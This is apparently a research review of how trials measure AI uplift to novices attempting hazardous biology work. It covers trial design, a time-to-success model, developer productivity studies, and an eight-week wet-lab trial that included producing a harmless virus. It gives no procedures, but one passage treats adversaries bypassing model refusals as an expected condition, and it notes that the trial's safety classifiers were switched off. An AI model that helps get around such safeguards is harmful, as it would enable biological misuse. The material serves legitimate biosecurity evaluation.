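| Choice | Likely effect on measured uplift | Closest thing to a measurement |
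|---|---|---|
| One prescribed route and target | lower or higher, depending on the route | gaps from −5 to +61 points between tasks in Zhang and colleagues' trial |
| No teamwork | lower | – |
| No contact with outside helpers | higher | – |
| No study between sessions | lower | – |
| Weak motivation | lower on long projects, perhaps higher on short questions | – |
| Model refusals | lower | OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, where the two groups also differed in expertise |
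| Materials and equipment supplied | higher in percentage points | – |
| Steps separated | lower or higher, depending on the hardest step | – |
| No need for secrecy | higher in percentage points | – |
| Graders who accept a plausible plan | higher | finished procedures and confirmed results in the Los Alamos pilot |

**Route and target.** An adversary can pick whichever route AI helps with most, but people without AI can choose too, so a trial that prescribes one route can make uplift look too large or too small. Suppose that on one route 10% of novices succeed without AI and 40% with it, while on another 30% succeed either way. A trial of the first route would find a risk ratio of 4, and a trial of the second would find 1. If everyone could choose, 30% would succeed without AI and 40% with it, a ratio of 1.33. One of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed specifically warned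 that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others.

**Other people.** The Los Alamos researchers kept their volunteers apart because they had a lone attacker in mind, and they say that studying groups would matter for other kinds of threat. In a group, the best chatbot user could ask the questions while the most skilful member did the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues also blocked email, messaging and posting on forums. This probably hurt the control arm more, because the people with AI could still ask a question and get a reply. Outside the trial, an adversary without AI could ask a stranger online.

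Hong and colleagues also barred participants from studying the subject outside their four-hour sessions, which no adversary would accept. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, the ten people who answered written questions kept switching between arms, so anything they learned from a model one day could help them without it the next. That would raise the control scores and shrink the gap. On the virology test the control score was only 5%, so this learning can't have added more than five points to it, but it could still have considerably changed the ratio between the two arms' scores.

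Boredom may have widened the gap between people with and without AI on Zhang and colleagues' written questions. Most participants were staff on an hourly wage with no bonus for right answers, and they could stop once they felt they were getting nowhere. Someone with AI can get a decent answer with little effort, while someone without it needs determination. On a long laboratory project, bored people in both arms give up and fail, which narrows the gap. Real attackers could also persist far longer than volunteers. An attacker with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure would fail about a hundred times on average before quitting, whereas the Los Alamos volunteers had two attempts.

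Refusals lower the measured uplift, and may have done so in the 2024 trials. They belong in an estimate of what the public can get from a model, but not in an estimate of what an adversary could get after bypassing the safeguards. The public estimate can become outdated as soon as somebody publishes a workaround.

Testing the steps of a project separately can understate how much AI helps with the whole project. Suppose a project has five steps, and AI raises a novice's chance of success at each from 60% to 80%. A trial that tests the steps separately finds a ratio of 1.33 and a difference of 20 points for each. Someone who has to get all five right in a row succeeds about 8% of the time without AI and 33% with it, so the ratio is 4.2 and the difference is 25 points.

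If the project has a sixth step that AI doesn't help with, such as getting access to a laboratory, and only one novice in a hundred manages it, the chance of completing the whole project falls to about 0.08% without AI and 0.33% with it. The ratio is still 4.2, but the difference shrinks to a quarter of a percentage point. A trial that supplies the laboratory therefore gets the ratio right but greatly exaggerates the difference. Likewise, if the police stopped half of all projects, whether or not they used AI, the difference would halve and the ratio would stay the same. The ratio would change only if AI also helped people find a laboratory or avoid attention.

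Ho and Berg cite virology experts who say that well-equipped laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed, which suggests that these missing steps are difficult. They also report the counterargument that many people already have access to such laboratories. Those people can mostly skip the sixth step, so a trial that supplies a laboratory is much closer to their situation.

Supplying materials also makes failure easier to interpret. A technician at Los Alamos had checked that the procedure worked with the materials provided, so volunteers who failed could assume they had made a mistake. Someone who had bought their own would also have to consider whether the materials were bad, and a chatbot's answer to that question would be a guess because it had never seen them.

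Answers written with AI in Zhang and colleagues' trial were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists, and the researchers found them slightly less clear. Length and tidy structure earn no credit on questions with fixed answers, but a grader judging a free-form plan might mistake them for quality. The Los Alamos researchers therefore recommend outcomes that depend as little as possible on opinion, such as a measurement of the sample itself.

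## How the length of a trial changes the result

Ideally, researchers would give people the same task for 13 hours, eight weeks and a year, with and without AI, and compare the results. Without such an experiment, a simple model can at least show what to expect.

### A model of time and success

Imagine a project that takes a typical novice 1,000 hours without AI, about six months of full-time work, and 500 hours with it. Some people are much faster than this and others much slower. The chance that someone has succeeded within h hours is then

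Φ((ln h − ln M)/σ)

where M is the median time needed (1,000 or 500 hours), ln is the natural logarithm, and σ is the spread, meaning how much people differ from one another. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The logarithms make the times lopsided, since a slow person may need five times as long as a typical one but nobody can need less than zero hours. With σ = 1, about two-thirds of people without AI would need between 370 and 2,700 hours.

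The model is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real project. There is some indirect support for the spread, σ. METR, a research group that tests AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of these ratings, found that an error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. If the ratings move in proportion to the human times, σ is about 0.8, the natural logarithm of 2.3. Novices in an unfamiliar field may well differ more.

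A total of 156 hours is 39 four-hour sessions, or nearly eight weeks of weekdays. Without AI, M is 1,000. The logarithm of 156 is 5.05 and that of 1,000 is 6.91, so the formula gives Φ(−1.86), a 3.2% chance of success. With AI, M is 500, so the formula gives Φ(−1.16), or 12.2%.

| Hours worked | Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
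| 13 | 0.0007% | 0.013% | 19 | 0.01 |
| 156 | 3.2% | 12.2% | 3.9 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 76% | 1.5 | 26 |
| 4,000 | 92% | 98% | 1.07 | 6 |

In this model, an hour with AI is worth two hours without it, so a person with AI has the same chance of finishing within 156 hours as a person without it has within 312. In the early weeks only unusually fast people have finished, and doubling everyone's hours multiplies their number many times over. After two years of full-time work (4,000 hours), nearly everyone has finished, and doubling the hours adds little. The ratio between the share of people who have finished with AI and the share who have finished without it therefore falls throughout. The difference between the two shares peaks at 27 percentage points at about 700 hours and then shrinks.

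Suppose researchers ran the 156-hour trial perfectly and someone used the result to predict the success rate with AI after 1,000 hours, when half of the people without AI succeed. Multiplying 50% by the trial's ratio of 3.9 gives 195%, which is impossible. Adding the trial's difference of 9 percentage points gives 59%, well below the true figure of 76%.

At 260 hours (three months at 20 hours a week), the model gives success rates of 9% without AI and 26% with it, a ratio of 2.9 and a difference of 17 percentage points.

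### Floor effects

Researchers would almost certainly not see the ratio of 19 in a 13-hour trial. With 75 people in each arm, about as many as in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, there is a 99% chance that nobody succeeds. They would need about 7,600 people per arm to expect a single success with AI. The smaller trial would probably show no uplift, although the same model would add 26 percentage points to the success rate of people who kept going for six months.

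Zero successes out of 75 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%, by the usual 95% standard. Two arms with no successes therefore rule out a large gain within 13 hours, but they provide no evidence about what happens after 1,000 hours.

At 156 hours the floor effect is slightly weaker. The researchers could expect two or three successes without AI and nine with it, which would give them about an even chance, at best, of a statistically significant result. The measured ratio could range from 9 (nine successes against one) to 2.25 (nine against four), depending on a few people in the control arm. Hong and colleagues' trial, which had few completions, was in a similar position.

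Researchers can avoid the floor by setting an easier task. The formula depends only on the ratio of hours allowed to hours needed, so a 13-hour trial of a task that takes 20 hours gives the same result as a 650-hour trial of one that takes 1,000. If AI cuts the 20 hours to 10, the success rates at 13 hours are 33% without AI and 60% with it, and 75 people per arm are enough to detect the difference in most trials. But to apply that result to the long project, researchers must assume that AI saves the same proportion of time on the whole project as on a small piece of it. The whole project also includes deciding what the pieces are, fitting them together and finding out which one caused a failure, and AI might help with these more or less than with the pieces.

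A short trial can also make AI look too important if the task is easy. After 156 hours on the same 20-hour task, 98% of people without AI and nearly 100% of those with it would have finished, so the 27-point gap at 13 hours would have shrunk to about two points. Short trials understate the long-run difference AI makes if the adversary's project is hard enough to take months, and overstate it if a determined person could finish without AI in a few weeks.

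Another way to avoid a floor effect is to give partial credit, as Anthropic did by counting critical failures in its virology protocols. But nobody knows how many hours of work separate a protocol with 6.6 critical failures from one with 4.3, so the scores can't be converted into a chance of success after several months.

### Changing the assumptions

The basic model assumes that AI is equally useful from the first hour to the last, that everyone would finish eventually, and that people with AI never stop improving. The table shows what happens when each assumption fails. Each cell gives the risk ratio, followed by the difference in percentage points.

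| Version of the model | 13 hours | 156 hours | 1,000 hours | 4,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 19; 0 | 3.9; 9 | 1.5; 26 | 1.07; 6 |
| Users need 100 hours to learn to use AI well | 2.3; 0 | 2.3; 4 | 1.5; 24 | 1.07; 6 |
| Fewer people give up with AI | 25; 0 | 5.2; 8 | 2.0; 30 | 1.4; 23 |
| The AI arm stops improving at 1,000 hours | 19; 0 | 3.9; 9 | 1.5; 26 | 0.82; −16 |

A newcomer may need practice before a chatbot is much use. The second row shows a hypothetical case in which an hour with AI is worth only 1.2 hours without it for the first 100 hours, and two hours after that. The ratio drops to 1.6 at 100 hours, rises to 2.4 at 200 as the practice starts to help, and falls back to 1.5 by 1,000, rather than falling steadily. Researchers who stopped at 100 hours would find a smaller ratio and a smaller difference than at 200. This is the clearest way a short trial could understate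 even the ratio.

People working alone for months may also give up. In the third row, 40% of people without AI never finish, and an assistant that is always available cuts this to 20%. Success then levels off at 60% and 80%, so the gap never closes. There is some evidence that failure is common enough to matter. METR's original analysis used only the times of people who succeeded. When ErnestScribbler also counted the failed attempts, the estimated length of task that AI models could manage rose by 28–47%, because the tasks were harder for people than the successes suggested. But adversaries who are more persistent than volunteers would be closer to the basic model.

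In the last row, people with AI improve as before for 1,000 hours and then get stuck at 76%, perhaps because they have relied on the model's answers and learned little. The control arm catches up at 2,000 hours and is 16 points ahead by 4,000. Any trial shorter than a year of full-time work would find that AI helped. But a real adversary who got stuck could stop using the model and go back to textbooks, so this is close to a worst case for the AI arm.

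The ratio also depends heavily on the spread. If σ is 2 instead of 1, the success rates at 13 hours are 1.5% and 3.4%, so the ratio is 2.3 instead of 19, and it falls only to 1.3 by 1,000 hours. Most of the very high early ratio in the basic model therefore comes from an assumption about how rare unusually fast people are, and nobody appears to have measured how rare they are for a hazardous project.

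In all these versions, the difference in success on a project of this size is much larger at 1,000 hours than at 13. The ratio at 13 hours varies by a factor of ten between versions. The assumption about practice is the easiest to check, because millions of people have now used AI for months.

### Whether people get better at using AI

A trial of experienced programmers found no sign of improvement over their first few dozen hours of using AI. For the METR study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. The researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Most developers used the code editor Cursor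 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Jobs took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively. This is a reason to be careful with claims by participants in Anthropic's exercises that they couldn't have finished without the model. Those participants used much better models and may well be right, but people are poor judges of what they would have done without AI.

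Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. AI slowed down those who had about as much as the others, and Becker and colleagues found no clear learning effect over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. If this held for novices in a hazardous field, the basic model would be closer to the truth than the version with 100 hours of practice. But the researchers warn that they had too little data to compare subgroups reliably, so they could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Unlike novices, these developers already knew their code well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large time savings for people working on unfamiliar code, which is closer to the position of an adversary learning a new field.

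The result had changed within a year. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers were an estimated 18% faster with AI, although the interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new developers were an estimated 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. The returning developers had gained practice, but the AI tools had also improved greatly, and many developers had moved to agents, which carry out whole tasks with little supervision. The trial therefore can't separate gains in the developers' skill from improvements in the tools.

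METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back jobs they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Another did none of the jobs randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger than it measured, because the people and jobs with the most to gain from AI were missing.

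The same problem would be worse in a months-long trial of hazardous skills, because the control arm would have to do without AI throughout, and the people who rely on AI most would be the most likely to decline or drop out. METR's proposed remedies include shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone does the same fixed task. These would keep people in the trial, but a shorter experiment also gives them less time to get better at using AI.

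The largest body of data on experience comes from ordinary users. In a report on learning curves, Anthropic (2026) used conversations from one week in February 2026 to compare Claude users who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer ones. The long-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. Experienced users might bring easier requests, so Anthropic also compared users doing the same narrow type of task, and the gap shrank to about 3 points. After further adjustments for country, type of use and the model chosen, the gap was about 4 points. Long-standing users also handed over whole tasks less often and spent more time revising the work with Claude.

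This gap may not come from practice at all. People who signed up early may have been more skilled from the start, and those who got poor results may have left, leaving only the successful ones to count. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities. The study also didn't follow the same people over time. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded. Someone who signed up six months ago may have used Claude every day or only twice.

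If the gap comes from practice, it is modest for a single conversation but could add up over a long project. Anthropic describes the unadjusted gap as a 10% higher success rate. Someone with that advantage on each of ten steps, with one attempt at each, would be about 2.6 times as likely to get all ten right (1.1 to the tenth power). If an adversary could retry failed steps, the advantage would raise the final chance of success by less, but it would still save time because fewer retries would be needed.

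Knowledge of the subject may matter more than familiarity with the chatbot. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 sessions with the company's programming agent, found that the agent did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the field. This is consistent with the idea that a person gets more from AI as their knowledge grows, but doesn't show it, because the study compared different people.

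*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. But the tools improved while the employees got better at using them, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the two effects. It also found that even employees in non-technical jobs would need half of their working week to read everything their AI agents produced, so human attention had become the bottleneck. A lone adversary would run into the same limit and have to choose between checking the AI's work and trusting it, which could slow progress before the project is finished.

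None of these studies measured how much months of practice improve a novice's results with AI on a hard project. Their findings are consistent with a gain of a few percentage points per conversation, or with a larger gain that the arrival of better models has hidden.

### Measuring the time saved

Researchers can also measure how much faster people reach a given result with AI. In the basic model, people with AI are twice as fast at every trial length, while the ratio of success rates falls from 19 to almost 1 as trials get longer. If AI's help were really constant, the speedup measured in a short trial would also apply to a long project. The ratio of success rates and the difference between them would not.

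METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this approach, published in November. The researchers asked every participant to speed up the same script for fine-tuning an AI model (training it further for a particular purpose). They randomly assigned each participant Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and allowed eight hours of active human time. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached with Opus 4.6 after eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

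This design avoids two of the problems above. A script's running time can improve a little or a lot, so people who miss a target still add information, which makes a floor effect less likely. Nobody has to work without AI, so the people who depend on it most have no reason to decline to take part. But without a control arm, the pilot can't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. It covered one programming task over a single working day, and METR presents it as a test of the method.

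The result is still relevant to a slow project, because the two AI models came out only about four months apart and an adversary can switch to a better one halfway through. Suppose the adversary in the basic model works 20 hours a week and after eight weeks gets an AI model that makes the remaining work go 1.8 times as fast. The chance of success after 260 hours rises from 26% to 35%. The speed-up would be smaller for a project done partly in a laboratory. If half of the remaining hours were physical work that the new AI model couldn't shorten, the remaining work would go only about 1.3 times as fast.

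Switching models could sometimes matter far more than this. In August 2025 Anthropic asked employees with no background in robotics to control a four-legged robot, and a team with Claude Opus 4.1 got much further than a team with only the internet. The model couldn't do the tasks alone. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that, less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 did all the tasks the participants had completed, without human help and about 20 times as fast as the fastest team. This was one set of tasks with one robot, and Ilie and colleagues say that AI is far from having solved robotics. Even so, a prediction based on the 2025 experiment of how long such tasks would take with AI would have been badly wrong within ten months. Paskov and colleagues list this kind of change among the threats to uplift trials in general, since users' skill, the models and the tools available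 to people without AI can all change during a trial or soon after it ends.

People also change what they work on as AI gets better. In a May 2026 note, METR distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before they had AI, uplift on the tasks they choose once they have it, and the gain in the value of their work. It shows that the three can be very different. METR's November pilot measured time saved on a task the researchers had chosen. An adversary who switched to a route better suited to the model could save more time than a fixed task would show.

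## The eight-week laboratory trial

The longest uplift trial published so far gave novices 156 hours in a working laboratory and tested the samples they produced. Hong and colleagues ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the research non-profit behind the trial, calls it the largest and longest in-person randomised trial on AI and biology. Slightly fewer people completed the main sequence of tasks with AI than without it, but only nine people completed it in total, and the rest of the data look somewhat better for AI.

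### How the trial worked

The 153 participants came from the Boston area, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates. Half had a background in biological subjects, so many knew some biology despite having little laboratory experience. Participants came in for four hours every weekday and received an hourly wage and a completion bonus.

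All participants first took a four-hour lesson in using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm. The AI arm could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. Two newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available in the last weeks of the trial.

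The trial had five tasks: pipetting (handling tiny volumes of liquid accurately), cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the core sequence, which stands in for the work of making a virus in a laboratory.

Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to choose their own methods and equipment and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt a task as often as they liked and work on several at once, but pipetting came first, and they had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production. Staff trained them in safety but gave no technical help.

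To keep the grading blind, each participant worked under an alias such as "Wise Wolf". Two coordinators who had no part in the grading collected the samples and shuffled those from both arms together before measurement. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance but later changed three criteria. On the second day, they made it easier to move on from pipetting because few people were passing. Before anyone had submitted a cloning sample, they reduced the amount of DNA that task required. After the trial, but before they knew who had been in which arm, they lowered the threshold for virus production.

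The Frontier Model Forum, whose members build the models, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

### Nine successes

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference of −1.4 percentage points. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut a novice's chances by about three-quarters, multiplied them by more than two and a half, or had any effect in between.

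The interval is wide because very few people succeeded. If two more people had finished with AI and one fewer without it, the ratio would have been about 1.5, and the headline would have been that AI helps. Active Site acknowledges that one or two lucky participants can change the result.

Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes. Their pilot work suggested that about 19% of people would finish without AI and 40% with it, and 75 people per arm would have been enough to detect a gap that size 90% of the time. But only 6.6% of the control arm succeeded. At that rate, an AI model that doubled a novice's odds, raising the success rate to about 12%, would have produced a significant result only 36% of the time. The trial would have missed even a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time. The time model predicted a similar floor effect for a trial of this length.

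Other people had expected more successes too. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) to predict the result before it was known. The table gives each group's median forecasts and, in the last two columns, figures calculated from those medians.

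| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | 8 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 | 15 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest from the actual success rates. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, although 17 people are too few to be sure that virologists in general would forecast worse.

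The trial's interval for the difference ends at 6.9 points, which rules out the 15-point gain the typical forecaster expected and the smaller gains implied by the virologists' and superforecasters' medians. The interval for the ratio ends at 2.62, above every ratio in the table. So the trial showed that forecasters had overestimated how many novices would succeed within eight weeks, but not that they had overestimated how much AI multiplies a novice's chances, and someone who expected AI to double those chances could still be right.

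Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, still considers the result very informative. In a post for METR (2026), Righetti points out that experts had disagreed widely about how much novices can do without AI, and that the trial gave them a baseline. That seems right, and the baseline is probably the most reliable finding from the main outcome.

The result also changed some forecasters' views of the danger. Before they knew the result, their median estimate was a 0.3% chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. When 65 of them answered again three months later, knowing the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median was 0.2%. They expected 7% of the AI arm to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

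Parry and colleagues also report that most forecasters expected success in the eight-week tasks to correlate with success in a full-scale version of the work over several months. Nobody has tested this, and it is the assumption that matters most for applying the trial's results to a patient adversary.

### Results on the separate tasks

More people succeeded on the separate tasks than on the whole core sequence, so the task results are more informative about AI's effect. The intervals are 95% intervals.

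| Task | Success with AI | Success without AI | Risk ratio (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the gaps was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance, with chance alone producing a gap at least that large in AI's favour about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without it, a significant difference by the trial's standard. But Hong and colleagues didn't adjust for having tested several tasks, and with that many comparisons one can easily look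 significant by luck.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It assumes that AI's effect on one task is evidence about its effect on the others, and it allows for differences in skill between participants. The model estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helps at all. (The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence.) The estimate for the core sequence is 1.32. The researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Much of its information presumably comes from cell culture, where successes and failures were both common.

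The pooled estimate for the core sequence is still a better guide than the nine successes alone. The virologists' forecasts of both success rates were far too high, but the ratio between the two forecasts, 1.3, is almost the same as the pooled estimate.

People with AI also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI arm was ahead on every step except the last step of cloning. These results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. In a model that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that AI users got further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

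Much of AI's benefit seems to have come from helping people get started. In the cloning task, people with AI asked for materials sooner than people without it, but they didn't ask for the right ones any sooner.

### What the trial suggests about longer learning

The cell culture results are the best evidence that AI speeds people up over several weeks. Half of the AI arm had succeeded by day 31, compared with day 45 for the control arm. Successful participants typically needed three attempts with AI and four without. For pipetting, they typically needed five attempts with AI and eight without. Needing fewer attempts would save an adversary time and materials.

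The control arm reached the halfway mark only about a week before the trial ended, so the trial can't show whether it would have caught up. The speed-up also doesn't show that people using the model learned more, because they had access to it throughout and nobody tested them without it.

The time model from the previous section can roughly extend these results to a longer project. If people differ as much as the model assumes (σ = 1), a 6.6% success rate after 156 hours implies that a typical novice would need about 700 hours to finish the core sequence without AI. The table shows the projected results after 1,000 hours if AI speeds people up by a constant factor. The first row uses the pooled ratio of 1.32, and the second uses the largest difference within the trial's interval.

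| Assumed effect of AI at 156 hours | Implied speed-up | Success after 1,000 hours, without and with AI | Ratio, then difference, after 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio 1.32, difference 2 points | 1.16 times as fast | 64% and 69% | 1.08; 5 points |
| Ratio 2.0, difference 7 points | 1.5 times as fast | 64% and 77% | 1.2; 14 points |

In both cases the gain in percentage points at least doubles and the ratio shrinks towards 1. The numbers depend on an assumed spread, and the trial's interval also includes the possibility that AI slowed people down. But the numbers show why a gain of a few points in an eight-week trial isn't an upper limit on the gain in a six-month project.

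Other results suggest that months of AI use might add less than expected. People who used AI more didn't do significantly better at cell culture. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (chunks of text, mostly short words or parts of words). Each standard step up in use raised the odds of success by an estimated 39%. The interval around that estimate runs from 29% lower to 173% higher, so the trial can't rule out a large benefit or a moderate harm. Heavy use is also hard to interpret, because someone who keeps failing has more reason to ask for help.

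Experience with AI before the trial didn't predict a larger benefit either. Scores on a nonverbal reasoning test, which participants took at the end, were a better predictor of success. The odds of succeeding at cell culture nearly doubled for each standard deviation increase in score. The score predicted success about as well in both arms, which suggests that AI didn't replace whatever ability the test measures.

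Between week 2 and week 8, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the control arm became more convinced that it would have helped. Both arms reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the change to the models' limitations. In exit surveys, both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

Losing faith in the model doesn't necessarily mean that people had stopped learning. Someone who has followed a few confident but wrong suggestions may have learned when to distrust it, which would be useful over a longer project. The control arm's opinions are weaker evidence, since its members were guessing about help they had never had. Even the developers in the METR trial, who had used AI, misjudged its effect.

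Several features of the trial limited how much anyone could learn:

- **Study time.** The ban on studying outside sessions applied to both arms. Fifty minutes of reading every evening would have added about 47 hours, or 30% to each person's total. An adversary could spend that time asking a model to explain the day's failure.
- **AI training.** The four-hour lesson used general examples and covered pictures and documents, but 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image. That count leaves out Claude, whose records didn't include uploads, so the true share may be lower. Righetti, in the post for METR, suggests that many participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and that other people may need months to build useful tools on top of a new model. If so, the trial would underestimate what AI can do in the real world.
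- **Total time.** The 156 hours are equivalent to about four weeks of full-time work, and the last task only became available in session 23. Hong and colleagues themselves suggest that future trials may need to be longer.

The work in the trial was also easier than it would be for an adversary. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not require anyone to combine them into one project.

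### Failures caused by wrong advice

The cloning task was the only one where the AI arm did worse, and later work has changed the explanation for this. Participants first planned at a computer, choosing materials and a method, and then did the hands-on work. According to the original analysis, 60 people in the AI arm requested materials and 56 of them chose correctly, but only 12 completed the task. It looked as though 44 people had known what to do but couldn't carry it out.

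*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, checked this explanation using participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. Many people counted as correct had requested several options, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that 27 people had used the wrong materials in their last attempt, including the four already counted as wrong, and another four had the right materials but the wrong method.

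That leaves 29 people who could have succeeded. Twelve of them (41%) did, compared with 21% under the original count. So hands-on work stopped far fewer people than it had seemed to, and wrong choices during planning stopped more. The transcripts showed that the models often gave incorrect advice.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. If all 60 people had made the right choices and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task. That is 32% of the AI arm, compared with 18% of the control arm. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, and some may have chosen wrongly for reasons unrelated to the model. But if it were right, the one task where AI seemed to hurt would have had the largest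 gain in percentage points.

A persistent adversary who lacks manual skill has to practise, which takes time whichever model they use, but one whose model gives bad advice can improve by switching to a better model, perhaps without learning anything. The forecasters who expected only 7% of the AI arm to succeed in a 2026 repeat answered before this analysis came out, and some of them might now choose a higher number. No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published yet, so the improvement in advice hasn't been tested with people at the bench.

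### Is hands-on skill the barrier?

The trial partly tested an older argument about tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera argues that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship, which reading the entire internet can't replace. On this view, delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and the senses, which AI models don't pick up from their training, so a novice would fail even if a chatbot explained the work perfectly.

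Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey take the opposite view in a 2025 RAND paper, which Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia describes in his post *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026). Brent and McKelvey argue that people use the idea of tacit knowledge too loosely, and propose breaking it down into separate abilities, many of which an AI model could put into words. They conclude that safety assessments shouldn't presume tacit knowledge is a barrier, and that models from late 2024 could already give meaningful help.

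One of their examples is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who built a bomb without any scientific training by using information from the internet and solving problems as they came up. The case shows that persistence can make up for a lack of formal training, but it is a single case, chosen because the plot succeeded, and it doesn't show how many people tried something similar and gave up. Breivik also had no AI. If persistent people can do this kind of work without it, the success rate without AI after several months is well above zero, which makes the long-run ratio smaller.

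In the SecureBio article *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that a novice can learn manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. Following a protocol in order and recognising common failures take weeks to months to learn, adapting a protocol to new conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. These figures are the judgement of a group of scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, rather than measurements. Jia and colleagues conclude that inexperience is a weak safeguard, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic skills.

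The eight-week trial supports parts of both views. Without AI or a teacher, 78% of the control arm passed the pipetting task and 55% succeeded at cell culture, which people usually learn from a mentor. That fits the estimate that basic skills take weeks to learn. But far fewer people managed cloning or virus production, and very few managed all three core tasks. If the estimates are roughly right, a novice starts to become competent at routine work after about eight weeks, so a trial of that length provides little evidence about skills that take longer.

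AI gave the clearest gain in cell culture, where people have to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, and no gain in cloning, where much of the difficulty was at the computer. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that hands-on skill is what AI can't provide. If that fully explained the results, AI should have helped most with planning and least with work that depends on touch and sight. The models of 2025 could guide hands-on work a little but couldn't plan cloning reliably.

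YouTube's popularity suggests that people learn some skills best by watching them. Revill and Jefferson (2023) argue that information and communications technology had already partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. The control arm also had access to that technology, which may partly explain why it did so well at cell culture and why AI added only a modest amount.

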